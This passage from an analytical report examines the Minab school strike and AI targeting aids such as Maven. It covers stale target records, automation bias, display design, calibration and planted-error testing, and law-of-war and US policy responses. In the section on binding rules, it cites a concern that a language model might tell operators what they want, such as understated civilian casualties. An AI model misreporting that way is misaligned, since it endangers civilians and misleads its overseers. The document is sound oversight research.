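A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that no evidence linked the company's software to the error and that Palantir "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies." Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data, but said that people who use such tools often come to understand them differently from what the contract says.

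Palantir's denial and the officials' account could both be true if Maven did everything the contract required but staff skipped a check because they thought Maven had made it. In the example of three independent reviewers, replacing one with a tool that doesn't make that check raises the share of missed errors from 0.8% to 4%, even if the tool never malfunctions. Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the functions have already caught some anomalies. Their addition suggests that Maven didn't make those checks in February, but it doesn't prove that the lack of them caused the strike.

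Albergotti reports that former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign instead blamed the thousands of people who gather intelligence, study satellite images and maintain target lists. Minab was a fixed site that the US would have selected in advance, probably from a list built up over decades. On this account, AI is mostly used to identify unknown or moving targets and would have been unlikely to make this mistake. A closer analysis of the images or an internet search might have revealed the school, which Reuters found by scanning Iranian business listings.

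Albergotti's sources make a convincing case that the error began years before the war, when the building changed use and people failed to update its record. Bloomberg's later reporting supports this. The sources' claim that AI would have avoided the error is less convincing. Software can search business listings only if someone builds and uses it for that purpose, and its ability to compare two photographs doesn't help unless someone asks it to.

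The article appeared on 18 March, less than three weeks after the strike and before investigators submitted their report in April. Choosing between "humans" and "AI" also leaves out the possibility that people misunderstood what the software checked. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and Project Maven's founding director, told Albergotti that there would be a risk of relying too much on machine outputs and cutting short human review.

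Just Security suggests that a system such as Maven may have "laundered" the old mistake into the strike plan by giving it a false appearance of analytical support. This is a hypothesis about how staff read the system's output, and the analysis notes that officials had called an AI cause unlikely. Bloomberg reported that the wrong classification went into Maven and came out as a recommendation, which makes the hypothesis more plausible. Proving it would require knowing what staff saw. If the screen showed the imagery's date and they ignored it, the main problem was how they used the display. If the screen hid the date, or showed a newer processing date, the display misled them.

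Just Security compares Minab with the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which reportedly relied on an outdated map. No AI recommendation was involved in that case, but the checks failed in a similar way. George Tenet, then CIA director, told Congress that later database reviews had been circular, because they validated the target using information that came from the original mistake. This kind of failure can happen without more advanced software, although such software can let more targets go through the same checks in a day.

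### How firm the evidence is

The physical evidence is much stronger than the evidence about what individual officials knew or thought. The accounts of the inquiry come mostly from people whose names and documents are not public:

| Claim | Main evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| The building was a school, separate from the base | Commercial satellite images and the school's online presence | Established |
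| An American Tomahawk missile hit it | Images of fragments, geolocated video of a Tomahawk hitting the base next door, and reports of the military's preliminary finding | Very strong, although the US has not publicly accepted responsibility |
| The target record was years out of date | Several news organisations' reports of the inquiry | Strong, and consistent with the images, but the record itself is not public |
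| An analyst noted changes in 2019 in an unlinked tool | People familiar with the inquiry; the New York Times reported a similar warning | Plausible, but it rests on unnamed people |
| Staff expected Maven to flag stale intelligence | Officials involved in the inquiry | Rests on unnamed people; the number of staff and their reasons are unknown |
| Nobody from the civilian-harm team reviewed the site | Officials involved in the inquiry | Rests on unnamed people |

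Officials who took part in an inquiry should know more about it than outsiders, but they choose what to disclose and may want to protect their own organisation or direct attention to another. Agreement between several articles adds little if they rely on the same officials. The two Los Angeles Times reports and the Straits Times report, for example, all carry Bloomberg's work, so they aren't three independent confirmations.

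President Trump initially blamed Iran for the strike. In July he said he didn't think anyone would ever be able to say what had happened. In September United Nations investigators reported that the US had failed to do "everything feasible to verify" the target, and that the failure "went beyond negligence".

Reports also differ on the number of missiles. Bloomberg reports that two Tomahawks hit the school and its grounds, while Just Security describes three strikes on the compound. Just Security says that the principal moved pupils into a prayer room after the first impact and called their parents, and that the second missile hit that room. It is unknown whether anyone reassessed the target between the strikes or whether the missiles were already on their way.

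Casualty figures vary by source and date. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) repeats the most detailed count, which the prosecutor in Minab gave in early April. *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (Press TV, 2026), from Iran's state broadcaster, gives a higher figure, 168.

| Source | Total killed | Children or pupils among them |
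|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg in the Los Angeles Times, June | Nearly 200 | About 120 |
| Bloomberg in the Los Angeles Times, September | More than 150 | At least 123 |
| Prosecutor in Minab, via DeCamp | 156 | 120 |
| Just Security | At least 165 | No separate figure |
| Press TV | 168 | No separate figure |

The prosecutor's total includes 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and a pregnant teacher's unborn child. It lists 73 boys and 47 girls, although Just Security and others call the school a girls' school. The different counts of children who died are close, so most of the disagreement is about the adults.

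The Pentagon's own report, which was under review at Central Command in June, could settle some of these questions. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a July CNN report that the military had also delayed an intelligence review related to the strike. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg article from mid-October, reports that top officials intended to withhold the findings until after the elections and that the House and Senate had each drafted provisions to force the Pentagon to hand the report over.

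On 20 October Hegseth told a reporter that there was "still an investigation ongoing" and that the Pentagon would release it when the time came, according to a transcript posted by Rupar (2026). The report was still unpublished in late November, nine months after the strike, according to an *Atlantic* article summarised in Wattan News Agency's *أسرار حرب إيران.. ماذا يخفي البنتاغون عن العالم؟*.

### When the system misread a live aircraft

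Errors can also occur when the data are up to date. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence units tracked two friendly aircraft by radar in real time, but the software put them in the wrong category. On 23 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

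The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the system had classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The classification rules were broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world, rather than only those Iraq might have used. In the F/A-18 case, the system misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

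As at Minab, the people who made the decision lacked other sources that might have exposed the error. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, so the aircraft sent no signal marking it as friendly. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the fullest available picture of the airspace. They had about one minute to decide. According to the board, their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system.

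In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, likewise reported that Patriot operated largely automatically and that operators had learned to trust its software. It also noted that with about 60 Patriot units deployed and some 41,000 coalition flights, there could have been millions of encounters between a Patriot radar and a friendly aircraft. With that many encounters, even a very rare misclassification could kill someone. Outdated records pose the same problem when there are many planned targets, because even a small share of wrong entries can include a school.

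The two kinds of error need different checks. A better classifier might have recognised the Tornado, and the crew of the Vincennes might have recognised an airliner if they had noticed that it was climbing. The British board concluded that if the Patriot crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting alone would not have helped at Minab, where the entry had been wrong for years despite several reviews.

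## How can a display be designed and tested so that its errors show?

No single design change will expose both a misread aircraft and an outdated target record, because the two errors need different checks. Most proposed remedies restore something that the interpretation layer removed, such as a date, a photograph or a disagreement between sensors. All of them require time, staff or screen space, and some have made people more willing to follow wrong advice.

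### How old a sighting is, and where nobody looked

The simplest remedy for a stale record is to show beside each symbol when a sensor or person last saw the object, rather than when the file last changed.

Forty minutes is old for a lorry and recent for a bridge, so software could give each type of moving object a shelf life:

shelf life = largest tolerable error in position / likely speed

A launcher that averages 30 km/h can move 500 metres in a minute. If an error of that size would spoil a strike, the launcher's reported position is usable for one minute, after which the display could grey out the symbol. A building stays where it is, but its use can change, so the headquarters would have to decide how long to rely on the last observation.

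Marking only the expired symbols adds less clutter than printing 244 timestamps on a map. But Bryant and Smith found that telling users about a ten-second delay did not make up for it. A timestamp is therefore more useful for prompting users to get a new picture than for helping them correct an old one.

A second remedy is to show differently what a sensor observed, what software inferred and what nobody observed. The map could use a solid symbol for a sighting, a hollow one for a predicted position and hatching for ground that no sensor has covered. NATO's dashed outline already has two other meanings, so designers would need new symbols. To draw the hatching, the system would also need a record of where the sensors looked.

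Missing information is hard to notice, even for a reviewer hunting for errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, then gave them to AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted something. The reviewers were programs rather than officers, but an unsearched square on a map presents a similar problem, and hatching the square makes the gap easier to notice.

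### One click to the original

A wrong label or a misleading summary is easier to catch if the reader can open the photograph or report behind it. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB mocked up a screen for guarding a military camp. When a wide-area sensor detects movement, a window shows that part of the live video. The officer can click on it for the threat analysis and close-up footage from another camera. That footage can contradict the first camera, whereas the original image only lets the officer check whether the software read it correctly.

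How a display presents links to sources affects whether people open them. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which only 10% to 28% of people clicked through to outside sources. In the paper's own experiment, 208 people each assessed an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims. For each claim, they could open two source documents on the same screen, with one click each. 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any.

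Conditions were favourable because participants had up to five minutes per claim and only had to judge whether to use the AI's verdict. They still used it 36% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 73% when it was right. Because everyone had access to the documents, the experiment can't show how many errors that access prevented.

Written explanations also reduced checking. Among people who saw no explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that saw one. If a headquarters puts a fluent summary above its sources, fewer people will probably open the sources.

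Reviewers can also catch more errors by opening more sources. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) had one AI model check short financial briefs on three companies, some of which contained a single wrong figure, such as one from an earlier period. The reviewer caught a third of the errors with one lookup in the companies' accounts and all of them with nine. When limited to one lookup, it chose the faulty line 32% of the time, compared with 15% for a random choice. Staff with time to open only a few sources could likewise start with the oldest records and the targets closest to civilian buildings.

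### Conflicting reports

Fusion can hide a disagreement between two sensors. A display could instead show both reports, for example by marking a vehicle "camera: launcher; radar: lorry", or by drawing both reported positions with a line between them.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) found that showing people an AI's separate verdicts on each type of data did not make them more careful. In the study, 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some saw only the AI's overall verdict, while others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications.

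| | Overall verdict only | Separate verdicts shown as well |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct advice | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 41.9% | 35.8% |

The separate verdicts made people more willing to accept advice, whether or not it was right, but only when the two verdicts agreed. When they conflicted, people decided much as they would have without seeing the conflict.

Mishra and colleagues chose the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether or not its two verdicts agreed, which made agreement worthless as evidence. Both verdicts came from the same language model, which was given the asking price each time. If they had come from two independent sensors, agreement would have been good evidence, and participants would have been right to respond to it. Agreement between two reports can mislead a headquarters in the same way when both rely on one photograph.

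They suggest showing the separate verdicts only when these conflict, along with why the conflict arose and what it means for reliability. They haven't tested this. Users might learn to read the absence of a warning as agreement, even when there was only one source.

### Outside data and a second team

To catch a wrong database entry like the one for the school in Minab, software could compare every target with public maps, business listings and lists of schools and hospitals, and flag any mismatch.

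Checking targets against public maps also produces false alarms. If ten of 1,000 targets were wrong, and the check caught seven of them but also flagged 5% of the other 990, staff would get about 57 flags. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take nine and a half hours of work, which is manageable before a planned campaign. But public maps have errors and gaps, and an enemy could add a false clinic to one to protect a base. Staff should therefore review a flagged target rather than remove it from the list automatically, and targets without a flag still need their normal review.

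A second team can catch errors that no listing reveals. The headquarters would give this team the coordinates and fresh imagery but not the label, and ask what is there, because a team that receives the original file first may only confirm it. The display would then show both answers.

Litvak's results support using reviewers that miss different errors, since the systems together caught 22 more errors than the best one alone. But all the systems read the same papers and missed the same seven deletions.

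Software might eventually do some of this work. Probasco and colleagues mention REASON, a US intelligence research programme meant to evaluate and challenge analysts' conclusions. Whether such a tool would count as a second team depends on where it gets its information.

### Explanations

Another common proposal is to have the software explain its advice, for example with heatmaps like the coloured overlays on the HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer periscope display. However, *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a medical review, warns that a heatmap may look plausible without reflecting the model's actual reasoning, and that it doesn't prevent overreliance.

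Explanations can make wrong advice more convincing. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people made a choice, saw an AI's suggestion and could then switch. When the suggestion was wrong, people with no AI experience switched to it in 73.3% of cases after reading a text explanation. People with AI experience did so in 36.9% of cases with a text explanation and 59.0% with a bar chart. These are descriptive figures that the study's statistical model did not test.

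Other experiments found small benefits or none. In Mishra and colleagues' study, explanations raised the share of correct decisions by about three percentage points. People accepted more of the correct advice but got no better at spotting the wrong advice. Even the best group, which had both explanations and separate verdicts, was right 66.9% of the time, when accepting all the advice would have made it right 75% of the time. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), neither text nor visual explanations significantly improved how well people matched their reliance to the AI's accuracy, but showing the AI's certainty did.

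*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people answering questions with an AI and found that explanations pointing to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

How useful an explanation is may depend on how much work it saves the person checking it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when using them to check the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. By that standard, "launcher, because of this tube", with an arrow on the photograph, is a useful explanation, because an officer can look at the tube and see that it is a fuel tank. "Its movements match those of a missile unit" is much less useful, because checking it might take an hour.

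### Asking for a judgment first

A display can also hide the software's label until the user has entered their own. Designers call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they accept advice. *AI Watchdog* reports that such steps have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have in one-off decisions. But it cites an experiment on judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three such steps failed to reduce bias among 373 participants.

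Entering a judgment first doesn't stop people from abandoning it. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people read medical images before seeing any AI feedback and could then change their answers. Wrong feedback still lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students, while correct feedback raised it by about 13 points in both cases. If those effects held elsewhere, the students would gain on balance as long as the AI was right more than about 42% of the time:

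9.6 / (9.6 + 13.0) ≈ 0.42

That is a low bar, but it counts every error equally.

Kokje and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, found that delaying the AI's advice and showing it selectively reduced overreliance, but people also ignored correct advice more often. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), earlier research found that people often called the most effective measures of this kind frustrating or cumbersome.

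Asking first also produces a record. The thyroid review recommends storing the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision. A headquarters that did this could count how often its officers corrected the software and how often the software led them to abandon a right answer.

### Checking the confidence scores

To test calibration, staff collect a few hundred or more of the system's labels, find out what was really there and sort the labels into bands by stated confidence. In this invented test, the software called 1,000 vehicles hostile:

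| Stated confidence | Vehicles | Average stated | Actually hostile | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–69% | 200 | 60% | 118 (59%) | 1 point |
| 70–89% | 300 | 80% | 213 (71%) | 9 points |
| 90–100% | 500 | 95% | 390 (78%) | 17 points |

The average gap, weighted by the number of vehicles, is 11.4 points. But the top band matters most to a commander who fires only above 90%. That commander would fire at all 500 vehicles in that band, and 110 of them would be harmless.

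Even the 78% may be misleading. If half of those 500 vehicles were in clear weather and half in snow, the software might have been right about 240 of the first group (96%) and 150 of the second (60%). Relying on the scores would then be reasonable in clear weather but dangerous in snow. Testers should therefore repeat the table for each kind of weather, terrain and object that matters.

A band with few cases in it gives little evidence of how accurate the software is. Software that is right 95% of the time will still get three or more out of 20 cases wrong in about 7.5% of tests. A bigger difficulty is finding out what was really there, which is easy on a training range but often impossible behind enemy lines.

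Good calibration alone isn't enough. In the invented launcher case, software that gave all 244 flagged vehicles a score of 18% would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't help anyone choose among them. The table would also leave out the five launchers that the detector missed, because they never received a score.

### Planting errors

A calibration test covers the software but not the people using it. To find out whether staff catch errors, testers can plant some in an exercise and count how many the staff miss.

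Airports already do this with their X-ray screeners. The system inserts stored images of guns, knives and bombs into pictures of real bags and tells screeners at once when they have found one. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million of these images, shown to 728 screeners at one airport over four years. Screeners who found more of the inserted images were also more likely to catch testers who tried to smuggle real prohibited items through.

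Screeners scored higher on the planted images than in the smuggling tests, where they found 79% of the items. Some planted images look artificial, which can make them easier to spot. A headquarters would have the same problem if its planted reports used an odd format or an unlikely place name. It took about 100 images per screener to separate good screeners from poor ones with minimal reliability, and nearly twice as many by the end of the study, when most scores were high.

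For a military display, the planted errors should include:

- a building whose use has changed since the database entry
- a vehicle with the wrong label and a high confidence score
- one photograph that appears as two independent reports
- a summary that leaves out the most important report
- a total from a query that counted the wrong thing

For the building, testers should change the real site on the exercise ground without updating the database. Another source, such as a new photograph, must be able to reveal the change. If none can, the test shows a gap in the sources rather than a mistake by the staff.

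Testers have to score what people do as well as how they classify what they see. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee doctors read breast scans alongside wrong AI estimates. In 19.4% of the cases they had classified correctly, they changed the patient's treatment plan to match the AI. An officer could similarly recognize that a building is a clinic but follow the AI and leave it on the strike list.

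Tests should also include the people who collect the system's data. The thyroid review describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients, and the AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator. A test that starts with clean, finished images would miss this variation.

The exercise also needs plenty of correct items, and testers should count how many of those the staff reject, because otherwise a team that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

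### How many planted errors are enough?

Suppose the staff catch all 30 errors in an exercise. If their true miss rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of catching all *n* errors is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%. For 30 trials it is 9.5%, because 0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer:

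| Planted errors, all caught | True miss rate could still be about |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single miss in 300 trials raises the highest plausible miss rate from 1% to about 1.6%. Testers would need about 475 trials with only one miss to show that the rate is no more than 1%.

Independent trials are hard to arrange. Showing one team 30 versions of the same trick is closer to running one trial than 30, since a team that falls for the first may fall for them all. The result also applies only to the kinds of error the testers thought of.

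The planted errors should also be rare, because people are more likely to miss things they seldom see. The airport planted threats in 2.9% of bags. At about that rate, an exercise with 300 planted errors would need roughly 10,000 items, which is a lot for one headquarters but possible for an army that pools results from many exercises.

Many experiments use far more errors than that. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes a test by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 80% and 20%. So few errors per reader give only a rough score for any one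 person, but the results show that a small test can reveal a large effect.

### Comparing staffs, and starting again after an update

To find out whether a display helps, testers need to compare at least two groups of similar staff working on the same problems with the same deadline, one with the new software and one with the tools it would replace. A 5% miss rate with the new software is worse than what it replaces if staff with the old tools miss 2%. Teams can switch tools halfway through and work on a fresh scenario, so that one strong team doesn't decide the result. Testers can also score the software alone to see whether the staff improve on its answers.

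Comparing how well two staffs catch planted errors takes more errors than many exercises could include. If one staff catches 80% and the other 90%, each must be tested on about 200 independent errors for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

A test result applies only to the version of the display that the staff used. A new language model, sensor, database or region can change the errors, and so can a small change to the screen, such as a different default threshold. Developers can easily rerun stored inputs through the new version and look for changed outputs. If the outputs or screen have changed in ways that affect decisions, staff need to repeat the exercise too.

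Test items need to be replaced regularly because users may come to recognise them. Scores at the airport rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the rise was due to skill and how much to familiarity with the images, even though the airport replaced at least 10% of them each year. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that military units go through a continuous cycle of certification and keep records of system flaws and user mistakes. Those records would also be a good source of new errors to plant.

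### What is already in use

Public information about fielded military systems is patchy, and some of them may have features that their owners haven't described.

| Measure | Known in military use | Unclear or still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Age of observation | Time stamps on many of the target packages that US forces sent to Ukraine | Whether every Maven symbol shows one |
| One click to the source | Maven users can check a detection's label | Access to the reports behind every summary |
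| Observed, inferred, unobserved | NATO's dashed outline for assumed identities | Marks for ground nobody searched |
| Conflicting reports | US Navy prototypes that showed evidence for and against | Use in Maven |
| Automatic checks | New Maven functions that flag inconsistent intelligence | Whether they use public maps or listings |
| Judgment before advice | Unclear | Tested in civilian experiments |
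| Second team | Optional target vetting with new imagery | A team that always works without the original label |
| Calibration tests | The US geospatial agency has criteria for judging models' accuracy and reliability | Results by confidence band for Maven |
| Planted errors | Unclear | Routine in airport screening |
| Unaided comparison | US Air Force trials of experimental tools | A comparison for Maven with the same tasks and deadline |

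### Air defence and planned strikes

The right amount of checking depends on how long the commander can wait. A Patriot crew with one minute to decide can't open three documents or call a second team. Even a 20-second request for their own judgment would use a third of that time. Their display has to do the checking in advance and show the results as a few marks they can read at a glance, such as an arrow for climbing or descending, or a warning that a track has no identification signal. Designers should leave out almost everything else, because a crowded screen can hide a fact the crew needs.

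Air-defence crews therefore depend more on testing done before they go on duty. Testers can run thousands of simulated aircraft through the software, with airliners and friendly jets mixed in. They should also measure how often extra caution lets a real missile through, because a crew that always waits may be killed.

Officers have more time to check a fixed building on a target list. Twenty seconds of independent judgment on each of 1,000 targets takes less than six hours of staff time, which a headquarters can spread over several people and days. It also has time to require a dated photograph, a check against public listings and a second team for the targets where a mistake would kill the most civilians. Clutter on the display matters less too, because an officer can look at one target at a time.

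A mobile launcher found during a campaign allows more time for checks than air defence but less than a planned strike. If it may drive away in ten minutes, staff have time to open the original image and ask for another sensor, but probably not to brief a second team. Using the display's air-defence settings would waste some of that time, while using the settings for planned strikes might let the launcher escape. The headquarters could set a separate list of required checks for each kind of decision before the fighting starts, when nobody is under pressure to shorten it.

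## Who has to check what the display says?

A list of required checks is of little use unless each check belongs to somebody. The table shows how the work on a planned US strike is divided, and which assumptions would leave a gap:

| Who | Responsible for | What they might assume |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Intelligence Agency | The record of what a site is | Targeting staff will look again before a strike |
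| Palantir | Software that meets the contract | The government's data are right |
| Soldiers who build dashboards | Which records a screen shows, and how | The records are current |
| Targeting officers | Confirming that the target is military | The agency's label is recent |
| Military lawyers | Whether the strike would be lawful | The description of the target is true |
| Commander | The decision and its results | Everyone else has done their part |

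On paper, US doctrine already requires target data to be current, and it requires targeting officers to review intelligence from all sources instead of accepting the label a target already has. Just Security explains that the agency's role does not relieve Central Command's targeting officers, lawyers and commander of their share of the duty to catch an old target record.

A shared duty to check is hard to enforce afterwards. According to Just Security, the most realistic charge over the Minab school strike is dereliction of duty under US military law. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone meant to hit a school, but they would have to show that a particular person had a duty to update the data and failed to do so. Just Security also says the offence applies only to people in uniform, which would exclude a civilian analyst or a company's engineer.

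How much the supplier must check depends largely on its contract. Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data, but some staff reportedly expected its software to flag outdated intelligence, so a record's age could go unchecked.

The Pentagon has been more explicit about computer code. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes guidance, in force since 8 September 2026, that makes developers fully accountable for code they write with AI. They must treat such code as unverified. A person must also approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function, though code that passes every review can still display a false record.

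Soldiers now make some of the choices that software companies used to make. In June 2026, Army instructors in Puerto Rico trained 12 soldiers from a support group to work with Maven's data, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service. They also copied the Maven products of the unit that the group was about to replace. This put the group months ahead of schedule, but copying a dashboard also copies its filters and cut-offs. Some of these may not suit the group's mission, and the people who chose them may have gone home. The group did appoint an officer to manage the copied dashboard.

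### What the laws of war require

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. They must also take constant care to spare civilians throughout the operation, so their duty continues after the attack is approved. These duties apply whatever tools they use. A red diamond marking the target as hostile on the screen is no defence if a further check was feasible and nobody made it.

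The United States is not a party to the protocol, although nearly all other NATO members are. According to Just Security, the duty to verify is customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. The Pentagon's law-of-war manual also includes precautions to protect civilians. But under the US position, an attack can be lawful if the attackers believed reasonably and in good faith that the target was military. After a mistake, the argument would be about whether it was reasonable to believe the display.

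How much checking is feasible depends on the time and resources available, so the law requires less of a Patriot crew than of staff planning a strike on a building. Just Security finds the use of years-old data at Minab hard to reconcile with this standard, because the building was a fixed site and unclassified satellite images showed that it had been converted.

Faster software could affect this standard in two opposite ways. If it can compare an old photograph with a new one in seconds, a check that once took too long becomes feasible. But if a headquarters uses the same software to attack 1,000 targets in a day, its staff have less time to check each one and may claim they could not have done more. Article 57 sets no minimum time or number of sources by which to judge that claim.

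The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched and dozens of countries have endorsed, deals more directly with how people read a display. It calls on states to train those who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its limitations and reduce the risk of automation bias. But it isn't legally binding and doesn't specify how long the training should last or how to test whether it worked.

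### The weapons directive and its limits

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, which must be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to *The NDAA*, an analysis of US defence legislation (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), an autonomous weapon typically needs senior officials' approval twice, once before formal development and again before use. The deputy defence secretary can waive this for an urgent military need, but the Pentagon must then notify Congress within 30 days.

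Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They blame a mistaken belief that such software preserves human judgment because a person still makes the decision. In their view, the software has already narrowed the choice before the person sees it.

If this reading of the directive's scope is right, the directive requires two rounds of senior approval for a missile that selects its own target but none for a program that recommends 1,000 targets to a person. The Pentagon also would not have to notify Congress of a waiver, because the program would not need one. The program may still have to pass other tests, such as those in its contract.

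On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced a new version. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) lists "accountability" among the memorandum's four pillars, but under that heading the memorandum prohibits using AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance. Another pillar, "assurance", is closer to the problem of a misleading display because it calls for reliable and controllable systems.

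### What Congress has done so far

The defence act for fiscal 2026 gives the Pentagon until June 2027 to develop a standard way of assessing the AI models it uses, and until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. A system is major if it has at least 500 users a year in the department, so Maven should qualify even though it isn't a weapon.

Basumallik and colleagues note that Congress set no performance thresholds. An assessment in January 2028 would come 22 months after Maven helped choose targets on the first day of the Iran war, and Maven's language model could have changed several times by then. The requirement might not cover a specialised tool used by one 20-person targeting cell. If the Pentagon counts an application that soldiers have built inside Maven as a separate system, the requirement might not cover that either.

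Congress is considering stronger rules in the bill for fiscal 2027. The House committee's draft would require the Pentagon to update its policy within a year and adopt procedures for identifying who authorises, supervises and ends any use of force involving "artificial intelligence-enabled systems". That wording could plausibly cover Maven.

The Senate committee's draft is more detailed. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), it would require human supervision, a way to intervene, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon's operational test office would check that systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts, although the proposed budget would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. A central repository would collect reports of failures and near misses.

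The records might be the most useful part, because after a strike like the one on Minab, investigators could use them to check whether the system had displayed the age of the evidence. But it is unclear how far the Senate's rules would apply to decision-support systems. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft essentially bans using AI to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The Pentagon could argue that Maven already meets that condition because a person approves every strike.

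None of this was law by mid-November. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that the House passed its bill 216 to 212 in July, but the Senate had not taken up its own version, and committee staff were negotiating a compromise. If Congress doesn't finish by 3 January 2027, both bills expire. The Senate draft's AI rules largely follow a bill by Jack Reed and Chris Coons. Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee in the new Congress, so similar rules could well return.

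### Six hours for operators, two for leaders

By June 2026 the Army had a standard set of Maven courses, according to DVIDS:

| Course | Length | Published content |
|---|---|---|
| Senior leaders' overview | 2 hours | None; the course is classified |
| Basic operators | 6 hours | Mapping and layering data |
| Basic builders | 40 hours | Turning raw data into applications |
| Advanced builders (in development) | 10 days | Automating data flows and building advanced applications |

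As of March, the U.S. Army had planned an eight-hour operators' course. It also planned to teach Maven to mid-career officers at its staff college, so that graduates would know the systems their units use. Soldiers have a manual with 70 tutorial videos and an AI chatbot that answers questions about procedures.

Neither account mentions automation bias, confidence scores, stale records or practice in catching errors. The courses may still cover them, especially the classified one, since a news release may not list everything a course teaches. But the published descriptions are about operating the software and building things with it, so an officer could learn to add a layer to a map in six hours without learning to ask when someone last checked its contents.

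In addition to a course, CSET recommends that operators involved in lethal operations pass an examination suited to their role, and that each unit have a "Responsible AI Officer" who reports mishaps, much as safety officers do. It also recommends that commanders set the times, places and circumstances in which staff may use a system. An armed force could adopt all of this without a new law.

Teaching people about automation bias is less certain to reduce it. Among the West Point cadets, knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. An exam that requires candidates to find a planted error would therefore be more informative than one that asks them to define automation bias.

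### The argument for binding rules

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to decision-support systems. A named person would be accountable for each engagement involving AI-generated targets or recommendations to use lethal force. Operators would review every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting process. Lawyers would have to review the systems as a means or method of warfare, and the systems would have to keep readable records of their reasoning. They also call for more testing, buying standards and training.

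Part of Rosen and Anderson-Samways's case is that language models can fail in ways that ordinary software does not. A model might give operators the answers they want, for example by understating expected civilian casualties when an accurate estimate would complicate the mission. Researchers have seen such failures in experiments, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways say only that they could occur in military operations.

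In *Transcending weapon systems*, a post on the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog, Klaus gives a reason not to leave checking to individual officers. He argues that once fast decisions become normal, staff may resist slowing down to verify the software's results, and colleagues may pressure those who stop to check. He adds that people who let software do their planning may lose the skills they need to challenge it. Klaus offers no measurements of either effect, but the first fits officials' accounts of the rush before the Minab strike. He calls for ethical frameworks and continuous training but does not propose a specific law.

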